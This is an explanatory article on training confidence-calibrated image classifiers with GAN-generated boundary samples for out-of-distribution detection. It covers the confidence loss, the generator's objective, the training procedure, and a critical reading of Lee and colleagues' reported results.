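# GAN-generated boundary samples for training confidence-calibrated classifiers

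## What problem are generated boundary samples meant to solve?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Eventually it will receive a picture that belongs to none of them. Generated boundary samples are artificial inputs that a second neural network produces, ideally at the edge of the classifier's training data, where examples are sparse. The classifier learns to give every class nearly equal probability for these samples, in the hope that it will then be unsure about unfamiliar inputs in general. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018.

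An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a photograph of a cat is OOD. Telling the two apart matters most when an unnoticed mistake could do serious harm. For example, if a medical system diagnoses every scan with high confidence, including scans unlike any in its training set, doctors get no warning that a diagnosis needs a second look.

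### No output for "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's probabilities always sum to one, and the largest is its confidence. A network trained only on cats and dogs must therefore divide the whole probability between "cat" and "dog", even when the picture shows an airplane. A 50/50 split would be a usable warning, but ordinary training does not encourage one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain that the network learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. An airplane that shares some of those features can be classified as a dog with high confidence.

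The softmax formula makes an even split unlikely. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top class to 87%, because the exponential magnifies small gaps. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, along with any information in that level about how well the input fits the known classes as a whole. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

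The best-known demonstration comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and it misclassified 1.69% of the test set. When they gave it random Gaussian noise, its average confidence was 91%, whereas an even split across the ten classes would have been 10%. Its average confidence was 92% on letters of the alphabet in assorted typefaces.

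### Turning confidence into a rejection rule

The simplest remedy is to accept the classifier's answer when its confidence is at least some threshold δ and treat the input as OOD otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this rule as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

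Suppose a digit classifier sees 20 digits and 10 letters, and with a threshold of δ = 0.90 it accepts 19 of the digits (95%) and 4 of the letters (40%). That 40% is the FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The TNR95 is the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, here 60%. Raising δ would reject more letters but also more digits.

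A third measure, AUROC, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD input. The 20 digits and 10 letters form 200 pairs, and if the digit scores higher in 170 of them, the AUROC is 85%. Perfect separation gives 100%, and chance gives 50%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's network was 91% confident about noise, but it was usually more confident about real digits, and the AUROC for telling them apart was 90%. A confidence threshold can therefore work even when confidence on unfamiliar inputs is high. It fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs get similar scores. In the same paper, a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 61%.

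The amount of overlap depends heavily on the classifier. Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested the baseline on photographs of scenes from LSUN. The TNR95 was 14.0% and the AUROC was 40.7%, which is worse than chance because the unfamiliar scene scored higher than the CIFAR-10 photograph more often than not. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) applied the same rule to the same pair of datasets with a more accurate network and got an AUROC of 95.4%. The difference supports Lee and colleagues' main argument, that the classifier's training limits how well a detector can work, but it also shows that the baseline result they started from was easy to improve on.

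Liang and colleagues improved the rule without retraining the network. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax. It also shifts each input's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For a CIFAR-10 network tested with OOD images from TinyImageNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

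Newer and larger networks have not removed the overlap. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence and three related scores. They trace the errors to two sources. Some familiar pictures get low confidence because they are ambiguous, for instance because they contain several of the known objects. Some unfamiliar pictures get high confidence, such as images of striped textures, which scored about as high as ordinary ImageNet photographs. They argue that confidence measures uncertainty about which known class is right, not about whether any of them is. The criticism also applies to classifiers trained on boundary samples, since they still choose among the same K classes.

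### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Lee and colleagues call their classifiers "confidence-calibrated", and the word needs care, because much of the literature uses it for something else.

In its usual sense, calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this ideal, researchers sort n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

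$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both, the ECE is 0.05. Guo and colleagues found that deep networks were generally overconfident by this measure. They also found that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data, corrected this surprisingly well. They assumed that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

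Lee and colleagues instead want low confidence on unfamiliar data. ECE cannot measure this because, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a fully OOD input has no correct label among the K classes, so there is no accuracy for confidence to match. Lee and colleagues therefore report detection scores such as AUROC and TNR95, and mention calibration in Guo's sense only as a possible future application.

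A classifier can have either property without the other. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it can lower the ECE without changing the AUROC. With more classes the order can change, and ODIN exploits this. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024) point out in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* that a model which ignores its input and always assigns every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common. Such a model is useless as both a classifier and a detector.

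Experiments support this separation. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave a low ECE on familiar images, but the ECE rose steadily as they distorted the images more. Most of the methods they tried on MNIST also gave confident answers to pictures of letters. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a penalty on calibration error improved calibration on familiar data but did not improve OOD detection, whereas training for low confidence on OOD examples improved detection drastically. Huang and colleagues warn that this second kind of training can push a model's confidence on familiar inputs below its accuracy.

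### Two tools: KL divergence and adversarial networks

To train for low confidence, one needs a number that says how far a prediction is from an even split. Lee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k} P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For example, if U is an even split over two classes and Q is a prediction of 90% and 10%, KL(U‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖U) is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If Q is 99% and 1%, the values are 1.61 and 0.64. As the prediction approaches certainty, the first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 0.69. Lee and colleagues put the even split first, so their penalty is largest for predictions that give some class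 almost no probability.

The other tool is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, devised as a way to produce artificial data that resemble a training set. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an artificial input G(z). The discriminator D receives an input, real or artificial, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts both around a single quantity, known as the minimax loss:

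$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, over real inputs x in the first term and over random vectors z in the second. The sum is high when the discriminator gives real inputs a probability near one and artificial inputs a probability near zero. Training updates the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. The generator can lower it only by making artificial inputs that the discriminator rates as real.

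For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated inputs. It outputs 0.75 where real inputs are three times as common as generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if the networks have unlimited capacity, the game is at its optimum when the two densities are equal and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

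In practice, the two sets of updates can keep undoing each other. The most common harmful result is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different random vectors to the same output or a few similar ones. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator of animal pictures keeps producing views of the same dog. A generator of boundary samples that collapsed this way would cover only one part of the edge of the data.

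An ordinary GAN is also unsuitable for this purpose because it is trained to produce samples indistinguishable from the training data, and a classifier should be confident about those. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the generator's loss so that its samples would resemble the training data without fully matching it.

### Why not simply collect unfamiliar examples?

The direct way to teach a classifier about unfamiliar inputs is to train it on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. One option is to add a reject class, numbered K+1, for everything outside the K known classes. Another is to keep the K classes and add a penalty, called the confidence loss, for predictions on OOD examples that are not uniform across the classes. Both options need OOD examples, but no one can draw a representative sample of everything outside the K classes.

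Li and colleagues showed how an unrepresentative reject class can fail. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and filled its reject class with cups and skyscrapers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which have more in common with the known classes than with the rejects.

Adding more OOD training examples helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues did not retrain at all, reasoning that the number of possible OOD inputs is unlimited. Lee and colleagues tested a toy classifier whose inputs were points in a square 100 units wide. They scattered 100 OOD training points over the square, about one for every 10-by-10 patch, but the classifier remained overconfident in areas close to the labelled data. Even that spacing is infeasible for images. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers,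 so ten steps along each axis would require $10^{3072}$ points. Lee and colleagues therefore had a generator place its samples close to the training data, where they expected each one to help most, instead of trying to cover the whole space.

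## How are the generator and the classifier trained together?

Lee and colleagues combined a loss for training the classifier, which requires OOD examples, with a loss for training a generator to produce them. The full method updates the classifier, the generator and a discriminator in turn, and one shared term links the classifier to the generator.

### The confidence loss

The classifier's loss has two parts:

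$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{out}}}\bigl[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]$$

Here θ denotes the classifier's weights, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to class y given input x, and U is the uniform distribution over the K classes. The in-distribution inputs have density $p_{\text{in}}$, and the OOD samples have density $p_{\text{out}}$.

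The first average is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It covers only the labelled training data. The loss for an example is 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

The second average is the uniformity penalty. It covers only OOD samples and needs no labels, because every OOD sample has the same target, the even split. For a single sample the penalty is

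$$KL(U \,\|\, P) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P_k$$

With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a penalty of 1.85. The penalty falls to 0.45 for a prediction of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, and to zero for an even split. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

For a labelled example, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $P_k - 1$ for the correct class and $P_k$ for every other class. For an OOD sample, the derivative of the penalty is $\beta(P_k - 1/K)$. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so the penalty lowers the logit of any class that has more than an even share of the probability and raises the others. This effect weakens as the prediction becomes more uniform. With ten classes, the derivative for the top logit is 0.81β at a confidence of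 0.91 but only 0.09β at 0.19.

The loss does not depend on where the OOD samples come from. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses real images instead of a generator. It fine-tunes an existing classifier, replacing the KL divergence with the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. The two differ only by the constant log K, so they train the network in the same way.

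A reject class is the obvious alternative to the penalty. Lee and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the OOD training data. Both classifiers had a TNR95 above 99% on new SVHN images. On LSUN scenes, which neither classifier was trained on, TNR95 was 0.0% with the reject class and 10.5% with the penalty. Lee and colleagues attributed the difference to the reject class overfitting to SVHN. With this OOD training set, both methods did worse on LSUN than ordinary training, which achieved 14.0%.

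The gap seems to close when the OOD training set is large and varied. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained both kinds of classifier on several such sets, including one of almost nine million photographs. The FPR95, averaged over five combinations of datasets, was 19.5% with the penalty and between 19.3% and 19.6% with a reject class, depending on the score used.

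### Two boxes of OOD points

The toy experiment with 100 scattered OOD points had a second half, which Lee and colleagues used to argue that OOD samples help most when they are close to the data. Each of the two classes followed a Gaussian distribution, which is a cloud of points around a centre. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 500 units each, trained on the confidence loss.

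In the run that left the classifier overconfident near the labelled data, the OOD points came from the whole square, from −50 to 50 along each axis. In the other run, the 100 OOD points came from a smaller square around the data, from −20 to 20. In that run, the classifier was confident only where the labelled points lay and unsure across the rest of the large square. The smaller square covers 16% of the large one, so the classifier was also unsure over a wide area where it had never seen an OOD point.

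The points were also about six times as dense in the smaller square, with one for every 16 units of area instead of one for every 100. Lee and colleagues expected that enough extra points in the large square would give the same result. They therefore claim that a fixed number of samples achieves more near the data than scattered everywhere.

The evidence is rather coarse because the map of the classifier's predictions on Lee and colleagues' poster has only three colour bands, which meet at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A point in the middle band can still have a confidence of almost 80%, so the map shows that the extreme predictions had gone, but not how close to 50/50 the rest were. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues later got a different result from their own two-dimensional runs (*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019).

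The result, if it holds, depends on knowing where to draw the smaller square. One can choose by looking at the data when it lies in a plane, but nobody can draw such a box by hand for images with 3,072 numbers each, so the generator does this job instead.

### The ideal classifier under this loss

The confidence loss determines exactly how unsure the classifier should be at each input, provided the network can make any prediction at any input and has unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a short proof of this.

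Take one input x. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the true probability that a familiar input at x belongs to class k, and let $q_k$ be the classifier's prediction. The input contributes the following to the loss, apart from a constant:

$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_k p(k \mid x)\log q_k \;-\; \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log q_k$$

Both sums contain the same logarithms, so they combine into a single sum, $-\sum_k w_k \log q_k$, with weights

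$$w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

The predictions must add up to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $q_k$ to zero gives $w_k / q_k = \mu$, so each $q_k$ is proportional to its weight. Summing over the classes gives $\mu = p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The best possible prediction is therefore

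$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and an even split. The weights depend on the two densities at x only through their ratio.

Suppose there are ten classes, β is 1, and the class at x is certain for any familiar input. Where familiar inputs are nine times as dense as OOD samples, the ideal confidence is 0.91. Where the densities are equal it is 0.55, and where OOD samples are nine times as dense it is 0.19, not far above the 0.10 of an even split. Changing β multiplies the density ratio:

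| $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ at x | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, derive the same formula differently, by treating the inputs a classifier will receive as a mixture of familiar and OOD ones. In this reading, β is the expected number of OOD inputs per familiar input. They also recommend taking into account how harmful an overconfident mistake would be when choosing β.

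The formula implies that the penalty need not reduce accuracy. It adds the same amount to every class before dividing, so the most probable class stays the most probable. Meinke and Hein point out that, in their model, this would hold even if the OOD samples came from the known classes. The classifier's confidence would fall, but its predictions would not change. A real network has limited capacity and might lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues raised that possibility but did not find a loss in their experiments.

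A drawback is that confidence can be just as low for familiar but ambiguous inputs as for OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with images of poker chips as the OOD training data. Each coin has a national side and a side that all countries share, and half the training photographs show the shared side. Every country is equally probable for a photograph of the shared side, so the ideal prediction is an even split whatever the density ratio. The ideal prediction for a poker chip is also an even split, so confidence can't be used to separate them, though a classifier with a reject class could do so easily. This illustrates the objection by Li and colleagues that confidence measures doubt about which class is right.

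The formula is also undefined wherever both densities are zero. The loss does not constrain the prediction there, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose OOD training data that could fall anywhere in the input space. Boundary samples are instead designed to stay close to the data, so the method depends on low confidence spreading outwards from them.

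The formula also shows how much harm samples from an ordinary GAN could do. If the generator were perfect, the ratio would be 1 for every familiar input. With ten classes and β = 1, the ideal confidence could then never exceed 0.55, even for the clearest picture.

### The generator's loss

Lee and colleagues kept the ordinary GAN loss and added the uniformity penalty to it, with the generated samples in place of OOD data:

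$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\bigl[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]$$

The density of the generated samples is $p_G$. At this stage the classifier's weights θ are fixed, and only the generator and the discriminator change.

The first average, the KL term, is small when the classifier's predictions on the generated samples are close to uniform, so it moves the samples towards inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. The other two averages make up the GAN term, which is small for the generator when the discriminator classifies its samples as real. This term keeps the samples near the training set.

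The generator's loss needs both the GAN term and the KL term. With only the GAN term, the generator would imitate the data, and with only the KL term, it could produce any input for which the classifier already gives an even split, however far from the data. Lee and colleagues base their argument on a classifier that already gives even predictions on all OOD samples. The KL term is then about zero for all of these samples, so it doesn't favour any of them. The GAN term is larger for samples far from the data, because the discriminator easily recognises them as artificial. The combined loss should therefore be lowest for samples just outside the in-distribution region, where the KL term has become small and the GAN term has not yet become large.

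An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off visible. For each sample x, the generator's cost is $\log(1 - D(x)) + \beta\, KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))$, and lower is better. Suppose that, out of ten classes, the classifier favours one and splits the rest of the probability evenly over the other nine:

| Generated sample | Discriminator's output | Classifier's confidence | Cost, β = 1 | Cost, β = 0.1 |
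|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the data | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.16 | −0.51 |
| At the edge of the data | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Far from the data | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With β = 1, the edge sample gives the generator the lowest loss. With β = 0.1, the KL term has little effect, and the generator gets a lower loss by imitating the data. If β were very large, even slight confidence at the edge would add a lot to the loss, and samples further out would have comparable losses. β therefore helps determine where the samples fall, as well as how strongly they affect the classifier.

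Lee and colleagues also interpret the KL term as a stand-in for the density of the data:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \exp\bigl(KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr)$$

On this reading, the more confident the classifier is on an input, the more common such inputs probably are in the training data. Lowering the KL term then amounts to lowering the logarithm of the data density, which pushes generated samples toward regions where training data is sparse. The paper notes that the term is closely related to the inception score, a standard measure of how realistic generated images look.

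The shortcut saves computation because it uses the classifier, which is available anyway. Dai and colleagues had earlier devised a similar GAN for semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. According to Lee and colleagues, that GAN needs a separate, already trained model of the data density, which may take a lot of computation to train or may not exist.

The approximation cannot be exact, because the KL divergence is never negative and the right-hand side is therefore never below 1, even for inputs that never occur. At most, the right-hand side can rank inputs from rare to common, and the ideal-classifier formula gives some support for this use. For inputs whose class is certain, the KL divergence rises with the ratio of $p_{\text{in}}$ to $p_{\text{out}}$. If the classifier was trained on OOD samples spread evenly over the space, $p_{\text{out}}$ is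 constant, so among these inputs a larger KL divergence means a higher $p_{\text{in}}$.

The ranking fails for ambiguous inputs. The shared side of the euro coin is as common in the training set as all the national sides together, yet its KL divergence is zero. More generally, a classifier can be unsure about an input because it lies between two known classes. It is also disputed whether the generated samples reach the edge of the data. A further assumption, that OOD samples are scattered evenly, fails once the generator supplies them.

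### The joint objective

So far each network has depended on a finished version of the other. The classifier needs good OOD samples, and the generator needs a classifier that is already unsure outside the data. Lee and colleagues resolve this by training them together, on the joint confidence loss:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}\bigl[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]}_{\text{shared KL term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p_G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]}_{\text{GAN}}$$

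The classifier's confidence loss combines the classification term and the KL term, and the generator's loss combines the KL term and the GAN term. The discriminator appears only in the GAN term, so it needs no class labels and has no direct connection to the classifier.

The classifier and the generator are both trained to lower the shared KL term, so they are not adversaries on this term. The classifier's update makes its predictions on the current samples more even, while the generator's update moves the samples to where the predictions are already more even. The generator's loss does not reward finding unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident.

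The penalty's derivative with respect to the logits vanishes when a prediction is uniform across classes, so the classifier learns least from the samples that best minimize the KL term. The GAN term has to offset this by keeping the samples close to the training data, where confidence is usually high and the penalty can still reduce it.

### One round of training

Slides from the Algorithmic Intelligence Lab, the research group behind the method, divide each training round into two steps, first updating the GAN and then the classifier. The GAN step contains two updates, so a round has three in total. Each update uses a small batch of M examples and changes one network while the other two stay fixed.

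1. **Discriminator.** Draw M random vectors $z_i$ and M training images $x_i$, and turn the vectors into samples $G(z_i)$. Adjust the discriminator's weights to *raise*
$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\log D(x_i) + \log(1 - D(G(z_i)))\bigr]$$
2. **Generator.** Draw M new random vectors. Adjust the generator's weights to *lower*
$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z_i))) + \beta\, KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid G(z_i)))\bigr]$$
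3. **Classifier.** Draw M new random vectors and M training images with their labels $y_i$. Adjust the classifier's weights to *lower*
$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \beta\, KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid G(z_i)))\bigr]$$

The first update is the same as in any GAN. The second trains the generator using gradients from the other two networks. The discriminator and the classifier each process the generated image, and backpropagation computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the discriminator's estimated probability that the image is real, or to make the classifier's prediction more even. The update then adjusts the generator's weights so that the same random vectors would produce images changed in roughly that way. The third update adds the generated images to the classifier's training inputs, and the confidence loss uses them as it would any OOD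 examples.

The next round starts with a slightly different classifier. Where its predictions have become closer to uniform, the KL term no longer keeps the generator away, so the GAN term can pull samples closer to the data. If the samples get too close, training on the labelled images raises the classifier's confidence there again, which raises the KL term. Lee and colleagues state that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update is meant to raise part of that objective.

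In the main image experiments, the classifier was a 13-layer VGGNet, a standard image network, and the GAN was a DCGAN, a widely used design for generating images. Training lasted 100 passes through the data, in batches of 64 or 128. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the batch size, the learning rate and β, which they varied from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. So the joint method trains without real OOD images, but the reported versions used some to choose their settings, and these came from the same datasets as the test images.

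Lee and colleagues also tried an optional addition to the generator's loss. The space outside the training data is much larger than the space inside, so they reasoned that the generated samples should be as varied as possible. A GAN gives no formula for its own density, and so no direct way to measure that variety. They borrowed a substitute, the pull-away term:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\bigl(G(z_i),\,G(z_j)\bigr)$$

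This term is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of samples in a batch. It equals 1 if all samples are identical, as in complete mode collapse, and 0 if every pair is at right angles. Lowering it spreads the samples out. Adding the term tended to improve detection, though not in every case, but Lee and colleagues left it out of the standard method because the gains were small and it made training more complex.

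After the last round of training, one can discard the generator and the discriminator. The classifier has the same layers and K outputs as an ordinarily trained one, so it takes no longer to run. A user can still apply a threshold to its confidence, with or without ODIN.

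## How much did the method improve detection, and did the gains hold in a later test?

In Lee and colleagues' original experiments, joint training raised detection scores for every pair of datasets they listed, in some cases from poor to nearly perfect. Another group later ran the same code on a stronger network, without tuning it for each test. The gain was small, and one of the three measures got worse on CIFAR-10. The original baseline and tuning both help explain the difference.

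### The original results

Lee and colleagues trained the 13-layer VGGNet separately on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and the 73,257 training images of house numbers in SVHN. A DCGAN supplied the boundary samples. They then tested each classifier by applying a plain confidence threshold to test images from its own dataset, mixed with OOD images from the other dataset, LSUN (scenes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes).

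For comparison, they trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with the confidence loss, using real outliers instead of generated ones. The outliers were SVHN images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN classifier. Each cell below gives TNR95 and then AUROC, in percent. An asterisk marks cases where the training outliers came from the same dataset as the OOD test images.

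| Classifier | OOD test images | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 62.6 | 99.9 / 99.9* | 90.1 / 97.6 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 / 64.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 99.6 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 / 61.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.9 / 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 / 46.6 | 99.8 / 99.9* | 25.4 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 / 39.6 | 9.9 / 31.8 | 35.0 / 72.0 |
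| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 / 40.7 | 10.5 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 75.1 |

The SVHN classifier became an almost perfect detector. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved a lot but was still a poor detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, it also accepted about 61% of the LSUN scenes and 75% of the SVHN house numbers. These figures are for the standard method, without the optional pull-away term.

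Joint training did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which agrees with the ideal-classifier formula. Accuracy rose from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and went from 93.82% to 93.81% on SVHN.

Joint training also improved detection with ODIN. A plain threshold on a jointly trained network typically did better than ODIN on an ordinary one, and ODIN on a jointly trained network did better still.

### Real outliers and an ordinary GAN

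The results with real outliers depended heavily on which outliers were used. Training with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers taught the SVHN classifier to reject practically everything other than house numbers, including Gaussian noise. House numbers were poor outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier, as they had been in the reject-class comparison. Training with them made the classifier worse at detecting TinyImageNet and LSUN images than ordinary training did.

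Lee and colleagues suggest that SVHN does not cover the range of unfamiliar images in the test. This seems plausible, since SVHN contains only digits, while CIFAR-10 has animals and vehicles against many backgrounds. They found a similar pattern when they trained a smaller network on SVHN: outliers from TinyImageNet or LSUN helped more than synthetic ones.

The paper calls it remarkable that joint training, which uses only in-distribution images, can outperform training with real outliers. It did so for the CIFAR-10 classifier on TinyImageNet and LSUN, the two datasets that were new to both methods. For the SVHN classifier, real outliers were slightly better on those two datasets. The generator was therefore most useful where the available real outliers were a bad choice.

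A second control replaced the modified generator with an ordinary GAN, trained beforehand to imitate the in-distribution data. Training on its samples still often improved detection. Lee and colleagues had expected some benefit, because real GANs are imperfect and accidentally produce a few samples in low-density regions. The modified GAN did better than the ordinary one in every comparison, which is the most direct evidence that the KL term in the generator's loss contributes something. But because the ordinary GAN also helped, part of the improvement over ordinary training comes from having generated images at all, wherever they lie.

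### A baseline with strange scores

The CIFAR-10 baseline's AUROC on real images was between 39.6% and 46.6%. Random guessing scores 50%, so even a weak method could show a gain over this baseline. On Gaussian noise, the baseline's AUROC was only 10.2%, but the table of joint training results doesn't include noise.

The low values are also hard to reconcile with the same network's detection accuracy, which is the share of images that the best single threshold sorts correctly when familiar and OOD images are equally common. Lee and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 63.2% for CIFAR-10 against LSUN, clearly better than chance.

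If we recorded only whether each image passed that threshold, and counted two images on the same side as a tie worth half a point, the AUROC would also be 63.2%. The reported AUROC was 40.7%. For both numbers to be right, the LSUN scene would need to have the higher confidence in at least four out of five pairs on the same side of the threshold. It is hard to see why a network that separates the two groups moderately well overall would order them backwards so consistently within each side.

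Rounding is a more likely cause. If a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds many of its probabilities to exactly 1, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. No threshold can separate those images, and a scoring program that gives no credit for ties would report too low an AUROC. The results for AlexNet, an older and smaller network, also suggest this. With ordinary training on SVHN, AlexNet's TNR95 on the three image datasets was slightly lower than VGGNet's (42% to 46%, compared with 46% to 49%), but its AUROC was much higher (88% to 90%, compared with 62% to 65%).

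If this explanation is correct, the jump in AUROC from 40.7% to 75.1% exaggerates the improvement. Detection accuracy and TNR95 depend less on how a program treats ties among the top scores, and joint training still improved both. Detection accuracy rose from 63.2% to 77.8% for CIFAR-10 against LSUN, and from 66.6% to 74.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### Settings chosen with the test sources in view

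The second problem with the design is that Lee and colleagues chose the settings that made the fewest detection errors on images set aside from each OOD dataset. In real use, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later. Lee and colleagues also reported the best test result for each method without stating how many runs they did or how much the results varied.

It is unclear whether all the methods benefited equally from tuning. The values of β they tried included zero, which is ordinary training, so a classifier tuned on LSUN images should hardly ever do worse on LSUN than the baseline. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN outliers did worse on LSUN, which suggests that they had not tuned it on those images. If they tuned the jointly trained classifier on LSUN, it had an advantage in the comparison between the two.

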